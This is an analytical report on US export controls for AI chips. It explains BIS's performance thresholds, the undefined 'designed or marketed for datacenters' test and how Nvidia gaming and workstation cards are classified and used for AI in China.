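# Can datacenter presumptions in AI chip export rules be verified when the same chip has several uses?

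## How the United States controls AI chips

The United States restricts the export of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Anyone who wants to send such a chip to China, or to one of several dozen other countries, needs a federal licence. The rules are stricter for some chips if they are "designed or marketed" for datacenters. Since January 2025, the companies that make and package advanced chips have also had to presume that their products are datacenter chips unless specified evidence shows otherwise. But the same processor can render a video game, steer a car or train a language model, so it is unclear what evidence could settle whether it is a datacenter chip.

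### The agency, the list and the country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), govern exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything inside the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or machinery. Whether a shipment of a covered item needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

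BIS's *The Commerce Control List* sets out which sensitive goods, software and technology are controlled. It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The most restricted tier of that entry is 3A090.a. Computers that contain such chips have a separate entry, 4A090. Goods that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most can be exported without a license.

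For the "where", BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. A country can belong to several at once.

| Group | What it stands for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and sensitive goods (BIS leaves out Malta, Russia and Ukraine) | Germany, Japan |
| A:5 | Close partners, to which exporters may send many controlled goods without applying for a licence | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
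| D:1 | National security concerns | China, Laos |
| D:4 | Concerns about missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |

The State Department decides which countries are in D:5, and BIS's *Country Groups* reproduces its list. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules nearly always refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau". The rules depend not only on where chips are shipped but also on where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters, so a German subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose.

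When an export requires a licence, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A country's group does not fully determine whether a licence is required. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5, a much more favourable group. But the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) kept the licence requirement for advanced chips except where the recipient and all end users are Emirati government agencies or companies that BIS has approved by name.

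### One chip from design to datacenter

Suppose a company in California designs a new processor. Like most chip designers, it owns no factory, so it sends the design to a foundry in Taiwan, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. (The rules call it a "front-end fabricator".) The foundry builds many copies of the circuit on a disc of silicon. A packager in Malaysia (an "OSAT" in the rules) cuts the disc into pieces called dies, mounts each die in a protective package and tests it. If the chip is meant for heavy AI work, the packager usually places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. A server maker in Taiwan builds the finished chips into computers. A reseller in Singapore buys the computers and sells them to a datacenter operator there, which rents computing time to customers it may never meet.

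BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of items out of the country. The only exporter in this chain is the designer, which exports the design file, since the chip itself has never been in the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so the foundry is a reexporter when it ships to Malaysia. The packager and the server maker are also reexporters. The reseller's sale crosses no border, so the EAR treat it as an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. These distinctions have limited effect because the chip rules generally apply to exports, reexports and transfers alike.

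BIS uses what it calls a foreign direct product rule to control chips made in Taiwan. A foreign-made chip that meets the terms of 3A090 is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major piece of that plant's equipment, is such a product. According to BIS, nobody makes the most advanced chips without American technology, software and tools, so in practice the rule covers all of them.

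A server can undergo a transfer without leaving its rack, because a change of end use counts as a transfer. Renting out computing time does not move any chips, but since November 2026 an operator abroad also needs a licence if it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau.

### Why one processor has many uses

The processor mainly at issue is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers first developed to draw images. To produce one frame of a game, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of many points by small tables of numbers and adds up the results, then does similar sums for the colour of every pixel. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, multiplies its inputs by very large tables of numbers and adds up the results. A car that recognises a pedestrian is running a neural network on pictures from its cameras. An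 engineer's workstation that simulates the airflow over a wing does much the same kind of arithmetic. All of these tasks repeatedly multiply two numbers and add a third, and a GPU has thousands of small units that do this at the same time.

The control list reflects the overlap in one of its broader chip entries, 3A991.p, which covers central processors, GPUs, neural processors, vision processors and several other types. BIS counts the same operation for each type, the "multiply-accumulate" (D = A × B + C).

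Makers also exploit the overlap. They can put one die on a gaming card with display sockets, a workstation card with more memory for film studios and engineers, and a board for datacenter servers. The products differ in memory, cooling, software, and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. These differences matter most in training a large model, where thousands of chips have to share results constantly. But the die does the same arithmetic in each product, so a card sold for games can still train a neural network, only less efficiently in a big group.

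### The two measures of performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, summed over all its processing units. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. A chip that could perform 100 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers would have a TPP of 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200.

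Multiplying by the bit length keeps the comparison fair. Many chips can do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and 200 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers would give the imaginary chip the same 3,200. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres and covers the logic dies made with modern, non-flat transistors. If the imaginary chip has 400 square millimetres of such silicon, its performance density is 3,200 ÷ 400 = 8. If the same circuitry were spread over 1,000 square millimetres, the density would fall to 3.2, though the chip would be just as powerful. Performance density is meant to address buyers who cannot get one large chip and order four small ones instead. Each small chip may have a modest TPP, but if they are built as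 densely as the large chip, the four together can do the same work.

### The rules since 2022

The series began on 7 October 2022, when BIS first required a licence to send chips above a set performance level to China. BIS then learned that chips just outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) therefore rewrote 3A090 around the two measures above and began to distinguish datacenter chips from others. It also extended the licence requirement to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or in A:6, a smaller group of partners that includes Israel.

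The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. It also controlled the trained weights of some AI models. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), followed on 16 January and created the datacenter presumption for foundries and packagers.

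Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A company that looked up the regulations in the summer of 2026 would have found a worldwide licence requirement. It would have needed BIS's separate guidance to learn that the agency was applying the requirement only to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except those also in A:5 or A:6) and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

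Policy towards China loosened in one respect during that time. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. The change covered Nvidia's H200, a powerful datacenter chip, along with its equivalents and weaker chips. It came with conditions such as independent testing in the United States.

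The Remote Access Rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It also introduced the licence requirement for datacenters that serve D:5 companies from abroad and narrowed the ways foundries and packagers can overcome the datacenter presumption. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that they reach a person, place or use the rules do not allow. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting conditions. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the list grew from about 40 countries to about 45.

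The November rule uses the phrase "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal texts of 2026 use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. An SI chip is the same as an AI chip, and the term implies nothing about how capable the software is.

### Five facts to verify

A graphics card can be powerful by BIS's measures, marketed for gaming, bought by a studio that intends to make films, installed in Singapore, and used one night to train a language model for a customer in Shenzhen. The card's performance, marketing, intended use, location and actual use can vary independently, and each needs a different kind of check.

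A chip's performance is a physical property, so in principle someone can verify it by calculating it from the design or by running the chip, but neither is simple. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a test run can establish only a lower bound. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that contracts may forbid foundries to study a customer's design file, and that the file may not make the chip's performance clear anyway. A packager can also combine several lower-performance dies into one high-performance product after they leave the foundry.

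A chip's design and marketing depend on its maker, so verifying them means comparing what the maker tells BIS with the maker's engineering choices, data sheets, advertisements and sales records. Even a thorough check may reveal nothing about any particular buyer.

A buyer's intent is harder to verify because nobody can inspect it. A seller can ask what the chips are for and check whether the answer fits the buyer's business, its owners and the size of the order. This can show only that the answer is consistent with those facts, and a buyer that answered honestly may still change its plans after delivery.

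A chip's location is also a physical property, so an inspector can check it by visiting a building and reading serial numbers. BIS has authority to carry out such post-shipment checks abroad. A signal from the chip might in principle do part of this job remotely. Either method establishes only where the chip was at the time of the check.

Actual use means which computations the chip performed, over what period and for whom. Verifying it requires a record of the work, such as an operator's logs or measurements from the machine, and some reason to trust that the record is complete. Actual use also changes fastest, since a GPU can finish drawing an image and start training a model within seconds.

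## The test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for datacenters

A seller classifies a chip under 3A090 by its performance and by what its maker designed and marketed it for. The buyer, destination and use matter only afterwards, when the seller works out whether a particular shipment needs a licence. The seller can calculate performance, at least in theory, but must also judge whether the chip is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", a phrase that BIS introduced in October 2023 and left undefined.

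BIS wanted the phrase to separate datacenter chips from "consumer-grade ICs" (integrated circuits). According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), an analysis of the October 2023 rules, BIS was concerned that advanced chips in datacenters can power frontier AI models with military applications, such as unmanned combat systems. It therefore set lower performance limits for datacenter chips than for others.

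### The wording of 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security printed the entry in full in February 2025. Paragraph a covers integrated circuits with a TPP "of 4800 or more", and also those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more. Paragraph b covers a band of weaker or less dense chips. Note 2 then takes some chips out again. Neither paragraph applies to "items that are not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is also below 4,800. Together, the paragraphs and the note give this result:

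| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for datacenters | Neither designed nor marketed for datacenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Outside 3A090 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| Anything lower | – | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |

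The phrase matters most for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, where it can move a chip from the most restricted tier to no tier.

A datacenter chip can still fall outside 3A090 if its performance is low enough. Nvidia built its H20 for Chinese datacenters with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the limits of paragraph b. In April 2025 the US government still told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of how fast the chip could exchange data with memory and other chips. So BIS can require a licence for a particular chip without changing 3A090.

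Under Note 2, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt only if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for datacenters, so either designing or marketing it for them is enough to bring the chip in. BIS did not write "mainly" or "only" in Note 2, though it uses such words elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Remote Access Rule limits its exemption for recommender systems to tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that job. The lack of any such limit in Note 2 suggests that a chip designed for both gamers and datacenters counts as a datacenter chip. But "designed for" has to mean something narrower than "able to run in", because almost any processor can run in a datacenter and hardly any chip would otherwise qualify for the exemption.

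The November 2026 rule appears not to have changed the performance thresholds. Neither Holland & Knight nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) includes new thresholds in its list of the rule's main changes. The phrase "designed or marketed" also remains, since Morrison Foerster describes a presumption that a foundry's advanced chips are "designed or marketed for data centers".

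### License Exception NAC

A licence exception in the EAR lets an exporter that meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. BIS created the exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in October 2023. NAC covers powerful chips in 3A090.a (a TPP of 4,800 or more) only if they are not designed or marketed for datacenters. It also covers the weaker chips in 3A090.b that are designed or marketed for datacenters. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, introduces NAC as an exception for consumer-grade chips, which is narrower than its scope.

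The phrase "designed or marketed" still has some effect above a total processing performance of 4,800. A top gaming chip and a top server chip both fall under 3A090.a, but only the gaming chip's seller can try to ship under License Exception NAC.

An exporter using NAC to ship to Macau, a D:5 country, or a company headquartered in either must notify BIS at least 25 days in advance. BIS reviews the transaction in that time and tells the exporter either to go ahead or to apply for a licence. Another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers the same chips for the other restricted destinations and requires no notice.

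An exporter of a powerful gaming chip has to describe the sale to BIS in a notice before making it, which gives BIS a chance to catch a doubtful classification. BIS gets no such notice for a chip with a TPP of 4,700 if the seller considers it a gaming chip, because in the seller's view the chip would then be outside 3A090 and need neither a licence nor an exception.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added further exceptions. Holland & Knight name two that BIS removed in November 2026, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. NAC predates the AI Diffusion Rule and is not one of the exceptions they name.

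### Who classifies a chip

No official has to examine a chip before its first sale. The exporter classifies its own goods, and a reseller usually relies on the maker's classification. BIS may see the classification if the exporter applies for a licence, sends an NAC notice or asks for a ruling, or if there is a later investigation.

BIS stated in 3A090 that the datacenter presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. When Nvidia sells a finished card, it still decides for itself whether the card was designed or marketed for datacenters.

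At a briefing on 6 November 2023, Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, explained how BIS expected sellers to apply the test. According to the edited transcript in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, a seller should first ask whether the chip was designed or marketed for datacenter use, then look at its TPP. BIS generally expects the manufacturer to know the answer. Kendler added that even without such marketing, "the item may be designed for data center use based on the technical characteristics". She suggested that anyone uncertain about a product could submit it to BIS for classification.

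Kendler's remark means that a company cannot escape the rule by removing the word "datacenter" from the brochure for a chip it built for server racks. But she did not list the characteristics that count or explain how many a chip needs. BIS answers companies' questions about their own products but does not routinely publish the answers, so other companies have few rulings to learn from.

BIS knew the phrase was vague. In October 2023, according to Rhodium Group, it asked the public how to define chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" more specifically, with comments due by 18 December. In February 2025, the entry for 3A090 listed related definitions as "N/A".

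### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090 in October 2022 as its most powerful gaming card. Nvidia's specifications give it about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the factor of 2 in BIS's formula:

TPP = 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

Since 5,285 is above 4,800, the card's processor falls under 3A090.a regardless of how Nvidia sells it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted at the time that the October 2023 criteria had extended controls to high-performing gaming chips as well as lower-performing datacenter chips.

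Nvidia's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission that month give some idea of how it read the rule. On 17 October it told investors that the new licence requirement covered chips above certain performance thresholds, including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. All of these except the RTX 4090 are server products. A week later Nvidia reported that the government had made part of the requirement effective immediately, for products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are designed or marketed for datacenters. This time it listed only the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

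The RTX 4090 meets the performance condition for the second list, so Nvidia most likely left it out because it regarded the chip as neither designed nor marketed for datacenters. This is not certain, because Nvidia was telling investors which shipments the change affected, not classifying its whole range. It also left out the L40, a server card with a TPP of about 5,800.

In December 2023 Nvidia released a version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090D. It has 14,592 of the small processing units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores, where the RTX 4090 has 16,384, and the same advertised peak clock speed:

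TPP = 5,285 × (14,592 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 4,707

An 11 per cent cut took the RTX 4090D below 4,800, but the card still exceeds the performance density limit for datacenter chips. Like the RTX 4090, it uses a die of about 608 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 7.7, well over the limit of 5.92. If it were designed or marketed for datacenters, it would be in 3A090.a, the same tier as Nvidia's best server chips. As a gaming card, it is outside 3A090 altogether.

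The card's position also depends on its advertised speed. A clock about 2 per cent faster would bring its TPP to 4,800. In its technical note, BIS assumes that the operations rate in the formula is the highest the manufacturer claims in its product literature. A regulator checking the card's performance therefore starts with the manufacturer's own claims, as does one checking its marketing.

A chipmaker that designs to the limit takes a commercial risk. Rhodium Group warned that any company selling high-end chips to China had to consider that BIS might change its performance measures after seeing how the industry worked around them.

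### Hard cases

The table below applies the thresholds to nine Nvidia cards. The TPP and density figures are calculated from published specifications and rounded. The last column assumes that BIS would accept Nvidia's description of each card's market.

| Card | Die | Nvidia's main market | TPP | Performance density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | AD104 | Servers | 1,940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
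| RTX 4070 Ti | AD104 | Gaming | 2,570 | 8.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| L40S | AD102 | Servers | 5,860 | 9.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | AD102 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC possible |
| RTX 4090D | AD102 | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | AD102 | Workstations | 5,830 | 9.6 | 3A090.a, NAC possible |
| RTX 5880 Ada | AD102 | Workstations | 4,435 | 7.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090 | GB202 | Gaming | 6,700 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, NAC possible |
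| RTX 5090D | GB202 | Gaming | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 |

Nvidia uses the same die, AD104, in the L4, a small, low-power server card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4's data sheet lists 485 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, about 242 trillion, so the TPP is 242 × 8, or about 1,940. The gaming card is about a third more powerful, yet the L4 is in the most restricted tier and the RTX 4070 Ti is not on the list.

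The L4 has twice as much memory and a shape that suits a server, so the result is not absurd. But it depends on whether the "integrated circuit" is the die or the finished chip as sold in a particular product. Nvidia designed the AD104 die for both gamers and datacenters, so on a literal version of the first reading, every product made from it is a datacenter chip. On the second reading, each product can have its own classification. Nvidia's October 2023 filings fit the second reading because they listed products, not dies. BIS's purpose fits it too, since the first reading would cover a large part of the gaming market.

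**A gaming card with a server-style cooler.** Most gaming cards have two or three fans that circulate air inside a roomy case. Servers hold cards close together and need air to pass straight through, so server cards usually have no fan or a single blower that pushes air out of one end. If a workshop replaces the fans on an RTX 4090D with a blower and sells the card to a server builder, the card is better suited to a datacenter. But its processor is unchanged, and 3A090 covers integrated circuits rather than cards.

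Circuit boards and computers come under other entries, chiefly 4A090, because of the chips inside them. In Note 4 BIS spelled out the consequence: a chip that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 does not bring the product around it into 4A090 either. A server full of RTX 4090Ds might therefore stay outside both entries, even if its builder advertises it only to datacenters. (BIS could still require a licence because of who is buying the server or what it is for.)

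The conclusion would change if the server builder's advertising counted as marketing of the chip. Note 2 does not specify whose marketing matters. Kendler spoke only of the manufacturer's marketing. That reading is easier to apply, because otherwise one reseller's web page could change the classification of every identical chip. But it also means that the manufacturer's intentions determine the status of machines the manufacturer never saw.

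Nvidia's workstation cards share some features with server products. The RTX 6000 Ada has 48 gigabytes of error-correcting memory, a blower fan, and support for software that lets several people share the card from a server. A studio can use these features to render film scenes, and an AI company can use them to run language models.

The RTX 6000 Ada's TPP is above 4,800, so the phrase "designed or marketed" decides only whether NAC is available for it. For the RTX 5880 Ada, a slower version that Nvidia released in January 2024, the phrase decides whether the card is on the list at all. If Kendler's technical characteristics include error-correcting memory and support for shared use, the RTX 5880 Ada moves from outside the list to the top tier.

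Nvidia has since made the difference explicit in its product names. It sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, launched in 2025, in a Workstation Edition and a Server Edition, with the same die and the same 96 gigabytes of memory. The Server Edition's name is strong evidence that Nvidia markets it for datacenters. Someone who examined only the processor in the Workstation Edition would have little reason to call it a different design.

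Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card launched in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, so 3A090.a covers it whether or not it is "designed or marketed" for datacenters. Nvidia and its partners advertise the card for AI as well as for games. That probably does not make it a datacenter chip, because the phrase in 3A090 concerns where a chip is used, not what it is used for, and a customer can run a language model on a desktop computer. The Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, has a reduced TPP of about 4,750, following the example of the RTX 4090D.

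### Can design and marketing be read from the product?

An inspector would find the phrase much easier to apply if the chip and its literature held the answer. The case for thinking that they do runs as follows:

1. Chips meant for datacenters have physical features that chips meant for other buyers lack.
2. A maker has to tell customers what a product is for, so its marketing is open to view.
3. If the features and the marketing point in different directions, there is a known way to settle which one prevails.
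4. Therefore anyone who has the product and its published literature can tell whether its maker designed or marketed it for datacenters.

Physical features do identify the most specialised datacenter chips. Nvidia's H100 has high-bandwidth memory, very fast links to other chips and no display output, so it is clearly not a gaming product. But some datacenter chips lack these features. The L40S has ordinary graphics memory and no such fast links, yet Nvidia itself listed it among datacenter products in October 2023. Some gaming cards have also had features typical of datacenter chips. AMD's Radeon VII of 2019 had high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 had a connector for linking two cards directly. Several server features together are therefore good evidence that a chip was designed for datacenters, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it wasn't.

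Examining a chip's design would not help with the mixed cases. In her 2023 briefing, Kendler invited ideas for tools that scan a design file to tell AI chips from other chips, and she understood such scans to be technically feasible. They might well distinguish an AI accelerator from a phone's radio chip, but not the L4 from the RTX 4070 Ti, because both use the same AD104 design.

Public marketing, which can include licence terms as well as advertising, is useful evidence. Nvidia's licence for its GeForce driver software forbids customers to use the software in datacenters, except for blockchain processing. With this term, Nvidia makes clear that it does not offer these cards for datacenters. The restriction also suits Nvidia commercially, since server cards cost far more, and it does not stop a GeForce card from working in a rack.

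A chip maker can do some of its marketing in private. Its sales staff can recommend a gaming or workstation card to a cloud company in a meeting without changing the data sheet. To detect this, an inspector would need the maker's internal presentations, correspondence and sales records. BIS can demand records in an investigation, but a customs officer, reseller or foreign government examining the card cannot see them.

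Kendler said that when a chip's features and marketing conflict, either one is enough, so a chip with datacenter features counts as a datacenter chip however it is marketed. That settles the case of an H100 marketed for gaming, but not that of a workstation card with some server features, because BIS has not published a list of which features count. BIS can rule on a particular card, and its ruling would bind the seller. Other people could then check the card's classification against the ruling, but they still could not work it out from the card itself.

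The argument therefore fails as a general method, although its conclusion is true of many individual products. It fails mostly for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, where the phrase "designed or marketed" also has the largest legal effect. BIS could avoid having to determine the maker's intent by applying the lower datacenter limits to every chip, but this would put the RTX 4070 Ti, which was never near the top of Nvidia's gaming range, in the same tier as the H100.

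## Gaming and workstation chips used for AI

Chinese companies have put graphics cards into AI servers since at least 2023, and in 2026 they tried to buy millions of them. An exporter needs a licence or License Exception NAC to send an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 to China, so one found in a Chinese server probably got there because of weak enforcement or arrived before the controls. But the RTX 4090D, as a gaming card, is outside 3A090, so a Chinese datacenter can buy it without anyone breaking a rule.

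### Rebuilt gaming cards

The conversions picked up after BIS tightened its controls in October 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators* describes how manufacturers desoldered the processor and memory chips from RTX 4090s and mounted them on circuit boards of their own design. One factory manager told the Financial Times that he had been responsible for dismantling more than 4,000 gaming cards in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The factory had also begun testing processors from the RTX 4090D.

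Rebuilding gaming cards is profitable because the rebuilt cards are thinner and have a single blower, so a server builder can fit several side by side. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* reported on a 2025 video on the Chinese site Bilibili that showed technicians rebuilding RTX 5090s this way.

Rebuilders can also add memory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that in April 2025 Chinese datacenters were selling refurbished RTX 4090Ds because they had more computing capacity than they needed. Some of the cards had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice what Nvidia fits, and sold for up to $5,500. Datacenters had therefore been using a card that the controls don't cover on the ground that it is not for datacenters.

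The evidence for 2026 is weaker. In October Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* described new footage of production lines converting the cards, but its figure of "probably thousands" a day is a guess. Digitec's *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* had already questioned a related photograph of stacked cards because the lettering looked AI-generated. The photographs and the video came through HKEPC, a Hong Kong outlet, so TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* advised caution about the video. The method matches the earlier accounts, so the conversions are probably real, but nobody has published a reliable count.

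### Workstation cards by the million

Companies that buy workstation cards don't need a workshop to modify them. In September 2025 several Chinese companies planned to order tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, a workstation card that Nvidia had slowed down for China. China's internet regulator then told them to stop, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In May 2026 Chinese customs also barred a reduced gaming card, the RTX 5090 D v2, as Peddie reported in *Second best not good enough, says China*. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and at times it has restricted this trade more than the US government has.

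A shortage of Chinese chips revived the use of gaming and workstation chips for AI. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million of these chips from Nvidia that year to use for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* says they were mostly the RTX Pro 6000D, RTX Pro 5000 and RTX 5090, and that they complied with US rules. That is doubtful for an ordinary RTX 5090, which is over the 4,800 limit. Either the buyers got the slower Chinese version, or exporters used license exception NAC, or some of the chips arrived illegally. So not all of the million can count as evidence against the datacenter designation.

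The newest card is the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia added to its website in September 2026 without a press release, as Lilly noted in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (2026). It has the same die and 21,760 cores as the RTX 5090, but 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and that Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million. According to the story, published by The Indian Express as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, the buyers want the cards mainly for running trained models. The firmest figure comes from Tansun Technology, a listed company in Shenzhen, which disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000.

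Estimates of how many cards Nvidia will deliver vary widely. Reuters' sources expected it to make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected Chinese buyers to receive about 1 per cent of their orders in the next few months and perhaps 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026) traces the 700,000 to one buyer's internal calculation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reported that in December The Information put Chinese orders above 10 million and Nvidia's planned production at 6 million over one to two years. Commercial deliveries are not due to begin until early 2027. The orders are good evidence of what Chinese companies want, but they have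 added almost nothing to China's computing power so far.

### What the cards lack

The table below compares the two graphics cards with two of Nvidia's datacenter chips, the H100 of 2022 and the newer B200. Two technical surveys, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), supply the figures for the datacenter chips. The arithmetic figure for the RTX Pro 5500 is inferred from press reports that the card needs no licence. If those reports are right, its TPP must be below 4,800, which allows fewer than 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia would then have slowed the card's AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090D.

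| Card | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 419 | 128 | $1,999 at launch, over $7,000 in late 2026 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 84 | 1,398 | Under 300 | 128 | About $11,000 in Chinese orders |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 990 | 900 | $25,000–30,000 |
| B200 | 192 | 8,000 | 2,250 | 1,800 | – |

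Memory size determines which models fit on a card. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It would need five RTX 5090s but only two H100s or two RTX Pro 5500s. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each cuts the total to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one RTX Pro 5500 but is slightly too much for one RTX 5090.

Memory speed limits how fast a model can write. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a typical model has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. If the model takes up 16 gigabytes, an RTX 5090 can read it about 112 times a second, so it can write at most about 112 tokens a second for a single user. The ceiling is about 209 for an H100 and 87 for an RTX Pro 5500. (Nvidia probably chose the RTX Pro 5500's memory speed with care, since the government reportedly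 set a limit of 1,400 gigabytes a second when it restricted the H20 in April 2025.)

In a stage called prefill, a model processes the user's prompt before generating an answer. It can process many prompt tokens each time it reads its parameters, so prefill depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. Tom's Hardware gives prefill as an example of the simpler work that Chinese companies assign to graphics cards. A company can use the cards for prefill and keep its better chips for generating answers.

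The slow link between cards is the main handicap in training a model too big for one chip. Engineers often split each multiplication across several chips, which then exchange partial results at every step. An H100 can exchange data about seven times as fast as an RTX 5090, and a B200 about fourteen times as fast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends machines with at least eight linked H100s for training models of 70 billion parameters or more. A workshop can give an RTX 5090 a new cooler and more memory, but it cannot add Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, because the processor does not support it.

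Nvidia also slows the RTX 5090 in a kind of arithmetic common in training, where chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model with these cards, reports that the RTX 5090 then runs at half its peak speed, or about 210 trillion operations a second. That is about a fifth of the H100's speed.

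### Measured performance

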